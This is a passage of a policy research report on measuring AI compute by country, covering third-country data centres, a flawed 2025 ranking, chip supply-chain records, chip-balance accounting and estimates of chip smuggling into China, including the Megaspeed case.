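Almost no public evidence exists for estimating how much AI compute Russia, Iran and North Korea have. All three, like China, are among the countries subject to the strictest US technology export controls. Any advanced American chips they have must be older purchases or have come through intermediaries, and neither would appear in Nvidia's sales by country. The November rule also restricts their companies' access to large amounts of compute in foreign data centres, and any such use would not be visible in their home countries.

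None of the three has a project on Europe 2031's list. Their absence is weak evidence that they have little compute, because public lists miss most of China's compute. Satellite images would probably show a campus as large as Horinger, but they could miss a few thousand chips in an ordinary building.

The table lists both documented sites and announced plans. The European figures in gigawatts are forecasts for 2031 that include existing sites. A dash means the works cited here give no usable figure.

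| Host country | Documented in operation | Announced or forecast | Known owners and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | None yet at Stargate UAE | 5 GW | G42 likely to own, OpenAI to use |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 3.5 GW | – |
| Malaysia | Over 1 million H100-equivalents at three Johor sites | Two sites for OpenAI, size unknown | Chip owners mostly unknown; users probably Chinese |
| Singapore | 1.6 GW of data centres of all kinds | – | – |
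| Indonesia | 84,000 H100-equivalents | 450 MW | Oracle owns |
| Thailand | – | Power scheme of up to 2 GW | – |
| Japan | 6,128 chips in one public machine | Sites of several hundred MW | Public and private |
| South Korea | – | 4 GW | – |
| Taiwan | – | – | – |
| India | – | 5 GW | – |
| France | – | 7.8 GW | – |
| Norway | 51,000 H100-equivalents at one site | 1.9 GW | CoreWeave owns, OpenAI may use |
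| Germany | – | 1.9 GW | – |
| Britain | – | At least one site above 500 MW | – |
| Canada | – | 3.6 GW | – |
| Brazil | – | 2.5 GW | – |
| Australia | 46,000 H100-equivalents at one site | Sites of several hundred MW | Firmus owns |
| Israel | – | Over 200,000 chips by 2030 | Cloud firms, several of them foreign |

### A ranking that counted plans as chips

A widely shared ranking from 2025 gives a very different picture. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the Texas data centre company TRG Datacenters, placed the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, Saudi Arabia third, and China seventh with 400,000. The ranking's figure for the UAE is nearly twice the 12 million H100-equivalents that the whole world had bought by mid-2025, and exceeds the world total of just over 15 million that The Decoder reported in January 2026.

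The ranking also gives each country's number of chips, and dividing one figure by the other shows an error. The chip counts come from TRG and Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site that popularised the list.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 5.7 million | 7 |
| UAE | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
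| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | about 250 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

No chip on sale in 2025 did the work of 123 H100s. A B300 does the work of about 2.5.

TRG almost certainly counted planned sites as existing ones. It drew on a database that Epoch AI now calls *GPU Clusters*, which includes operating, planned and decommissioned systems and has a status field to distinguish them. TRG used 746 clusters and placed 496 of them in its top ten countries, but Visuals for Humans found only 482 existing clusters worldwide with known locations and performance in the same database. It is also hard to see how the UAE could reach TRG's figure of 6.4 GW of power capacity without the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where nothing was running more than a year later.

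The absurd ratios probably arose because the database listed performance but no chip count for some planned campuses. Such a campus would add millions of H100-equivalents to a country's total but no chips. France and India have normal ratios, which suggests that the database had chip counts for their planned sites, but their totals are no more believable. France's 2.4 million H100-equivalents would have been a fifth of all the AI compute in the world at the time.

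China came seventh partly because the ranking counted planned systems as well as existing ones, which raises the total for nearly every country except China. So little information was available about China's plans that Federal Reserve economists using Epoch's data charted existing and planned systems separately and left China out of the chart of planned systems.

The ranking's figure is too high even as a forecast. Epoch projects that Stargate UAE will have about 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2028. At that density, 6.4 GW would support about 13 million H100-equivalents.

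The mistake spread anyway. The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world’s top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reported the ranking as news. Voronoi attributed China's low total to older processors. In 2026 another graphic on Voronoi included the claim that the ten countries "collectively operate" clusters equal to 79 million H100s, about twice what chipmakers had sold by that September. Epoch has since retired the database. If anyone had used the ranking as a baseline for compute declarations, an honest Emirati declaration would have seemed to conceal some 20 million H100-equivalents.

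### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This was 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. A similar share, 72%, is in the United States according to customs data, but some of the five companies' chips are abroad, and other firms own some of the chips in the United States.

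Comparing the two percentages gives only a rough idea of how much American-owned compute is abroad, because other American companies own chips too. CoreWeave had 850 MW of active data centre capacity around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for perhaps half a million H100-equivalents, or 2–3% of the world total. SpaceXAI probably had somewhat less. If all American owners outside the big five held 5% of world compute, Americans would own 76% of it and the United States would host 72%. At least 4% of world compute would then be American-owned and abroad, about a quarter of what third countries host. If those other owners held 10%, Americans would own more than half of third-country compute.

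This estimate is crude because the two percentages come from different datasets and cover slightly different periods. An error of two or three percentage points in either would change the result considerably. Still, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies run 48% of foreign data centre projects by investment, which falls within the range.

Foreign companies also own some AI compute in the United States. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, owns 22,500 B300s in New Jersey that Microsoft probably uses.

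Companies, rather than governments, appear to own most of the hardware in "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. A government that wanted to declare its sovereign compute would often have to ask a private firm for the numbers.

### Chinese tenants in Johor

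A data center in Johor, Malaysia, can have a landlord, a chip owner and a user from three different foreign countries. American rules have long barred exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, but until November 2026 they let a non-Chinese company buy those chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese one. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies were training new models in Singapore and Malaysia on chips leased from foreign operators. The developer DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and could train in China.

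ChinaTalk analyzed Epoch's site data in November 2026 and found that three sites in Johor held about 94% of the tracked overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The three are DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas campuses and Bridge's MY06. Most of the rest was at Oracle's site on Batam. If Batam's 84,000 H100-equivalents make up nearly all of the remaining 6%, the three Johor sites hold about 1.3 million. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, and would be 1.1 million if Johor's true share were 93% and 1.6 million if it were 95%.

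According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, that campus had 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. The October figure is partly a guess. Four buildings looked nearly finished in the spring, and Epoch allowed three months to complete them and three more to bring them to full capacity. It also had to infer which chips they hold. If their chips were no more efficient than those in the campus's first two buildings, the four would add about 160,000 H100-equivalents instead of 302,000. Epoch also leaves out the three oldest buildings, so the site total could be too high or too low.

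The evidence for Chinese tenants is strong but indirect. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a company it describes only as a global technology firm with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, and Bloomberg had already named ByteDance as DayOne's largest customer. Baxtel's *Bridge DC* lists ByteDance as the anchor tenant at MY06. ByteDance's share of revenue may differ from its share of AI chips, since it also needs ordinary servers for its video business.

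The owner of the chips is often harder to identify than the renter. Epoch lists the chip owner at Nusajaya as unknown. A data centre company such as DayOne supplies buildings, power and cooling, and a cloud company may own the hardware. ByteDance has at least one such arrangement in Malaysia. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 systems, worth over $2.5 billion. The systems would total about 91,000 H100-equivalents. If Aolani owns them, they would not appear in declarations by Chinese or American chip owners.

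In ChinaTalk's model, compute rented abroad makes up roughly a fifth of China's total supply in November 2026. The share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, for compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. iG reports a slightly higher estimate from IFP, that 24% of Chinese compute will come from abroad by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later.

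In April ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third. Its two estimates of the rented amount are similar. A third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it then credited to China is over 900,000, and the November figure is about 1.2 million. ChinaTalk mainly changed its estimate of China's other compute, since 1.2 million is a fifth of the total only if the total is about 6 million. The rented amount is the firmer figure because satellites can photograph the buildings that house the chips in Johor, while chips inside China are much harder to count.

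IFP places three quarters of the overseas capacity in Southeast Asia, but nearly all the capacity in ChinaTalk's count is in Johor and Batam. The simplest explanation is that Epoch tracks giant campuses, and the other quarter is at smaller or more distant sites where Chinese tenants share space with others. In that case, the 94% figure overstates how concentrated Chinese renting is. IFP also warns that cloud providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses.

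Chinese companies may lose access to this compute. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026 after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much compute as China's entire rented pool, but the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. If the new licensing rule forces the Chinese tenants out, China's total will fall by up to a fifth, but Malaysia's will stay the same because the chips will still be in Johor.

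### Which states matter on which measure

Malaysia has far more AI compute in operation than any other third country with documented sites. The Nordic countries together host a significant amount, and Indonesia and Australia each have one known sizeable site. Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore surely host much more than any list of AI sites shows, because much of their AI compute is in general cloud data centres.

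France has the most planned capacity, at almost 8 GW, followed by the UAE and India with 5 GW each, South Korea with 4 GW, Canada and Saudi Arabia with about 3.5 GW each, and Brazil with 2.5 GW. The UAE's ranking is the least secure because it depends on one campus, a limited supply of American chips and peace in the Gulf.

US companies are also the dominant owners of compute in third countries. If Stargate UAE opens as planned, G42 could make the UAE the most important owner among third countries. The Netherlands has Nebius, Australia has Firmus and Britain has Nscale, all young AI cloud companies with sites or plans abroad. Singapore-based DayOne controls buildings and power supplies in two neighbouring countries, regardless of who owns the chips.

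The largest known tenants of third-country compute are Chinese and American. ByteDance is the main one in Johor, and OpenAI is a planned tenant in Abu Dhabi and at Firmus's Malaysian sites. Malaysia ranks first among third countries when compute is counted by location, but none of the known large owners or tenants of the chips in Johor is Malaysian. Its government would therefore have to get the figures for a declaration from foreign firms.

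## Which third countries make the chips, and what could their records show?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but factories in third countries make nearly all of them. Taiwan fabricates and packages the processors, South Korea supplies most of the memory, and the Netherlands builds machines that both rely on. None of the three has a large documented AI site in operation, but their firms hold some of the best records of how many AI chips exist. A declaration regime would need such records to check whether the declarations account for all of those chips.

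### The route of one chip

Nvidia's B300 is made using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to WireScreen, which sells data on corporate ownership. Japanese companies contribute many smaller items, so no single market share measures Japan's role. For example, Shin-Etsu supplies silicon wafers, JSR supplies light-sensitive coatings, and Tokyo Electron makes the machines that apply the coatings.

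Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then makes the B300's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. TSMC controls about 90% of the world's capacity for chips this advanced, according to Epoch AI. WireScreen's rough breakdown by country gives South Korea 6%, the United States 3% and China 1%. TSMC's better-known market share covers all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for televisions. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that figure. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts South Korea's Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4% on the same measure, so it makes China look stronger in AI chips than it is.

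The B300 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it in large volumes. Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the three months to August 2025, when the whole market was worth about $9 billion on Epoch AI's estimates. The two Korean firms therefore had nearly four-fifths of the market.

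TSMC joins the logic dies and eight memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of packaging it calls CoWoS. TSMC has essentially all of the world's CoWoS capacity. The chip goes on sale about ten weeks after the logic wafer is complete.

Server assembly is less concentrated. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, but increasingly outside Taiwan. Mexico supplies roughly 40% of American AI server imports and overtook Taiwan in monthly server exports to the United States in May 2026, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed in Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub*. Companies also assemble servers in Malaysia and the United States.

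| Step | Main countries | Concentration | What the firms' records should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | One company | Machines sold and the factories that received them |
| Wafers, coatings, other tools | Japan and others | Many companies | Deliveries to each factory |
| Logic dies | Taiwan | About 90% at one company | Wafers for each chip design and customer |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Three companies, two of them Korean | Gigabytes sold to each customer |
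| Packaging | Taiwan | Nearly all at one company | Packages completed and packages scrapped |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, United States, Malaysia | A handful of large companies | Chips installed and first delivery address |

No single company has complete records. TSMC can count the B300s it packages, but its customer is Nvidia, so its records may not show which data centres received them. Foxconn may know the delivery address, but it has no record of the chips that other assemblers installed. ASML's sales show where advanced chips can be made, and they are easy to follow because they change slowly. But they don't show how many AI chips a factory made, and a list of EUV machines would miss SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors with older equipment.

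A reporting regime would need records from third countries for two reasons. The US government could order the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, to report their output, but China would have little reason to trust a count that came only from the US government. American designers also have no records of the parts that Asian suppliers sold to their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

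Third-country records wouldn't resolve every dispute over trust, because South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies and Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, also has no seat at the United Nations, so a regime run by a UN body would need a special arrangement with it.

### The chip balance

A chip balance compares the chips that factories have made with the chips that appear in declarations:

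chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips retired − chips declared

Suppose factories have produced 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as vendors had sold by the end of 2025, and owners have retired half a million. If everyone declares honestly, the declarations add up to 19.5 million and no compute is unaccounted for. But the regime's administrators have only an estimate of production. The table shows what happens if that estimate is 5% too high or too low.

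| What really happened | Estimated production | Retired | Declared | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners honest, estimate exact | 20 million | 0.5 million | 19.5 million | 0 |
| All owners honest, estimate 5% high | 21 million | 0.5 million | 19.5 million | 1 million |
| One million missing from declarations, estimate 5% low | 19 million | 0.5 million | 18.5 million | 0 |

A 5% error can therefore make it seem that a million H100-equivalents are missing when they never existed, or hide a million that do exist. That is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2 and about twelve times that of Huawei's Horinger site. If ten more states joined the regime, their chips would move from "unaccounted for" to "declared", but the margin would stay the same, because it is a share of world production and declarations don't improve the count of what factories made. The margin also grows with the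 stock, and at the 39 million H100-equivalents estimated for September 2026, 5% is almost two million.

Nvidia's shipments provide a rare test of how accurate an outside estimate can be. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwell chips (mostly B200s and B300s) outside China by October 2025. An earlier estimate by You and colleagues, based on Nvidia's revenue and typical prices, was 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, the Blackwell estimate was about 1.15 million H100-equivalents too low and the Hopper estimate was 300,000 too high. The total was therefore about 850,000 H100-equivalents too low, or roughly 5% of all the AI compute sold by then.

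So 5% is a realistic error for outsiders' estimates, at least for the vendor that publishes the most, but it would be optimistic for Amazon. You et al. estimate that Amazon had deployed between two and three million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, a range about 670,000 H100-equivalents wide.

The Nvidia case also shows why a regime should calculate the balance separately for each chip model. The two errors partly cancelled out, and in a single world total, an overcount of old chips could hide a real shortage of new ones.

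Producers' own records should be far more accurate than any of these estimates. Even so, a 0.5% error would amount to 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole Horinger site.

The result also depends on when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI assumes that installation takes three months, so if owners declared only running chips, about four million of the 20 million would seem to be missing even if none were hidden. Nvidia also had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. A production count includes those chips but a sales count does not, so production will match declarations only if someone also declares warehouse stock.

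### Checking the chips against their parts

Every chip model needs a known quantity of silicon, packaging and memory. Counts of these parts can therefore check the count of finished chips, which is one of the purposes given in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. In simplified form, the conversions are:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)
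- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)
- gigabytes of memory = chips × gigabytes per chip ÷ share of packages that work

Epoch AI measures memory in dollars because it lacks figures for the quantity sold, but a reporting regime with access to suppliers' records could count gigabytes.

Suppose a designer reports making one million B300s, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, and that 95% of packages work. The designer should have used about 303 million gigabytes. If the memory makers' records show 333 million, the extra 30 million would be enough for about 100,000 more chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents.

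The extra memory might be in a warehouse. In that case, the wafer counts would match the reported million chips, because stored memory uses no logic or packaging. If the wafer counts are also 10% too high, somebody tried to make more chips, but those chips may have failed. When a package fails, its logic dies and memory are lost too, so a drop in the success rate from 95% to about 86% would raise all three counts as much as 100,000 unreported chips would. Distinguishing failed packages from unreported chips would require TSMC's scrap records, and perhaps inspecting the scrap.

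Outsiders can already attempt a rough version of this check. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The world totals for wafers are sums of its quarterly and year-end figures.

| Part | World supply in 2025 | Used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion | about 90% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 640,000 wafers | about 87% | about 13% |
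| Advanced logic (3–5 nanometre) | about 3.8 million wafers | about 10% | about 90% |

Memory and packaging are much better checks than logic because AI chips use nearly all of their supply. Most advanced logic wafers go into phones, computers and other products, so a 1% error in the world wafer count equals a tenth of the four designers' output. Public wafer counts are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4–13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. TSMC's internal records would avoid the problem, since the company knows which design it prints on each wafer.

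Even memory provides only a coarse check when the data are public. At $15 a gigabyte, the unattributed 10% of the 2025 memory supply would be enough for about 800,000 B300s, or two million H100-equivalents. That is twice the margin in the worked example, and it comes from a single year's production. Much of it surely has an innocent explanation. Epoch AI does not track the chips of Meta, Microsoft or Huawei, for instance, and the unattributed share also includes suppliers' stocks and errors in the model.

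Agreement between the counts can mislead too, because Epoch AI calculates the designers' use of parts from its own estimates of chip sales. Figures from other analysts are a better test. JP Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers of packaging in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. For Google in 2025, JP Morgan estimates 96,000 and Epoch AI 81,000. JP Morgan's figure for Google may include chips that Google's manufacturing partner, Broadcom, made for other customers.

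Memory data have already provided an early sign of Chinese chip production. In the last quarter of 2024, the four American designers' chips could not account for about $2.65 billion of the $7.5 billion memory market. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped around seven million memory stacks to Chinese companies in December, just before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI values them at $1.3–1.7 billion. If each stack held 16 gigabytes, they could equip about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than the 800,000 AI chips of all types that Huawei made in 2025. South Korean export records could therefore have indicated a year of Chinese chip production before most of those chips were made.

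The size of the remainder was weaker evidence of Chinese buyers on its own. About a third of the memory supply was unattributed throughout 2024, so the last quarter's share hardly stood out. The sharp fall in that share to 15% in the following quarter, once the controls applied, is clearer evidence.

### Old chips, Chinese chips and trade secrets

Public production counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other large designers. The missing years matter fairly little. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing hardware in the year to January 2023. At the prices in You et al., that would have bought about 900,000 A100s, equivalent to 300,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Sales in earlier years were smaller still. But if owners declare chips made before the counts begin, those extra entries will offset missing newer chips in the total, which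 is another reason to count each model separately.

Retired chips are a growing problem. A typical chip lasts three to six years, according to You et al. At the prices they use, Nvidia's revenue up to January 2024 corresponds to roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By January 2027, owners would have retired all of those chips if they last three years and hardly any if they last six. A regime would need evidence of destruction, ideally by serial number, because a chip that an owner falsely reports as scrapped disappears from the balance.

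Chinese production is the largest gap in third countries' records. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Huawei AI chips, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. About 510,000 of those would use foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled, so Korean suppliers may have some record of where it first went. Another 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The remaining 750,000 would use a slower type, so a count based on high-bandwidth memory would not include them. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, an accurate count will depend much more on China's declarations.

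This gap is still fairly small in absolute terms. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, so a 5% error in Nvidia's figure would exceed Huawei's entire output. Precise American and Taiwanese records therefore matter more for a world total than a perfect Chinese count, but the Chinese count matters more for judging China's own declaration.

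Commercial secrecy hinders both. TSMC publishes its revenue by technology generation and broad use. High-performance computing supplied 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, but that category covers more than AI. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, and memory makers do not consistently report HBM sales separately. A chip balance would require quantities by model, customer and quarter. It would not require prices or chip designs, but order volumes alone could reveal the plans of TSMC customers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google to one another. The companies would presumably insist on reporting to a body that keeps their data confidential and publishes only totals.

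Producers' records also end at a chip's first delivery. Resale does not change the world balance, because somebody should still declare a chip that moves from Malaysia to Brazil. But if the declarations fall short, the balance shows only that chips are missing, and the manufacturer's last known address may be years out of date. Small losses may not show up in the balance. Even Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China through 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would fit within a 5% error.

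## How much compute could be hidden or miscounted?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is a small share of the world's AI compute, but more than any third country except Malaysia is known to host. Such diversion makes counts wrong because the chips are no longer with the buyer named in the sales records. Counts can also miss data centres that appear in no public list or declaration. Even people who report in good faith can get the number wrong, because they count on different dates, convert badly between chip models or guess what a building contains. Estimates of these problems cannot simply be added together, since a smuggled chip may sit in an unreported data centre and be counted twice.

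### Chips that leave the recorded buyer

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute (90% confidence interval) were smuggled to China through 2025. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's stock at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese firms legally rented abroad.

The study separately estimates how many smuggled chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many reach buyers in China. The two estimates should roughly match, because each smuggled chip has to do both.

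Epoch AI listed 12 reported cases of chips leaving, drawn from indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of the computing capacity. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its study.

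Epoch AI then discounted the list's total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted compute, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, but the discounts bring the median down to about 530,000.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, and the evidence for that rate is thin. Epoch AI based its estimate of the rate partly on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. If every allegation on the list were true, a 10% detection rate would imply 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and an 80% rate would imply 350,000.

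To estimate how many chips arrived, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by their yearly sales. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined range is narrower than either method's own range, partly because it averages the two. Averaging helps most when the errors are independent, but both methods rely on much the same newspaper investigations, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence. A range of about 200,000 to 2 million seems safer.

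*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, with 103,000 for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were older A100s.

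The two medians are close partly because Epoch AI took its 2024 assumptions about dealers from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, also starts from the CNAS figure. As a separate check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers the sellers' figures likely unreliable.

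### Two records of one shipment

Trade statistics offer evidence that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Epoch AI found that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China.

At the prices and chip mix that Epoch AI assumes for the Supermicro case, the trade gap equals about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. The gap is therefore a partial check on the smuggling estimate, not an addition to it, and it supports the view that smugglers moved at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese records may look more complete because selling restricted chips is legal within China.

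Some of the gap could have innocent causes. Two customs services may value the same goods differently or record them in different years. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next, so goods that pass through Hong Kong can show up in only one set of figures.

Customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. But the public category includes laptops as well as AI servers. Narrower codes exist for servers, yet they do not distinguish servers with Blackwell chips from ordinary ones. Epoch AI therefore describes the Malaysian gap only as consistent with smuggling.

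Individual documents provide firmer evidence, but of much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. In six months of Chinese procurement records, it found another 56 chips at universities and research institutes. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips named in documents.

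### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell smuggled chips from stored ones. *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*, in The Business Times, reports that the company began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming firm and that Nvidia certified it as a cloud partner in November 2023. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI calculates that the difference of 50,000 GPUs is about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

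A chip missing from a data centre may be in a warehouse. The largest discrepancy involved boards carrying Blackwell chips. After Bloomberg asked about them, Nvidia visited separate Megaspeed warehouses and confirmed that they held boards, but an Nvidia official would not say how many. If the warehouses held all 50,000 GPUs, none had been smuggled by then. Epoch AI's model allows for this.

Later evidence makes some diversion from Malaysia look likely, but does not establish that Megaspeed was responsible. In November 2026 Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a system of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, the system's Taiwanese assembler, traced it to a customer in Malaysia.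 Gigabyte did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

Companies linked to Alice Huang also used as much as $270 million of AI equipment to raise financing, according to Chinese central bank records that Reuters examined. Much of that equipment was listed at the same Shanghai site. Epoch AI's figures for Megaspeed imply a price of about $34,000 per GPU. At that price, $270 million would buy about 8,000 GPUs, or roughly a sixth of the gap.

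No government had brought charges over Megaspeed by early December 2026, and the company denies wrongdoing. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department is leading a parallel criminal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Singapore began investigating in February 2025. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

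On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them restricted technology. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the filing cites a "significant risk" of diversion. This is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

Nvidia staff and American officials both visited Megaspeed in 2025, and Nvidia repeatedly said that the chips were where they should be. Bloomberg found the discrepancy by comparing Nvidia's count with import records. The most useful lesson for anyone designing declarations is that inspectors can confirm what is at a known address by visiting it, but need a second record to know how much should be there.

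Nvidia also lacked full control over its supply chain. It put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, but in November an assembly partner delivered Blackwell chips to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which imported 17,544 of them that month. Those chips have nearly as much computing capacity as Firmus's data centre in Melbourne.

### Finding a data centre that nobody has reported

Satellite images reveal giant campuses far more reliably than small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes use, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. At that size, a satellite image may show a data centre without showing whether it runs AI. Baker and colleagues treat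 satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

Electricity records can reveal buildings that satellites miss, since a utility knows which customers draw several megawatts. The records would be much more useful to a government counting data centres on its own territory than to a foreign rival, which rarely has access to them. They would also produce many false leads. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Power use is also becoming a weaker signal as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, so the computing capacity that needs 6 MW today would need about 1.5 MW in three years.

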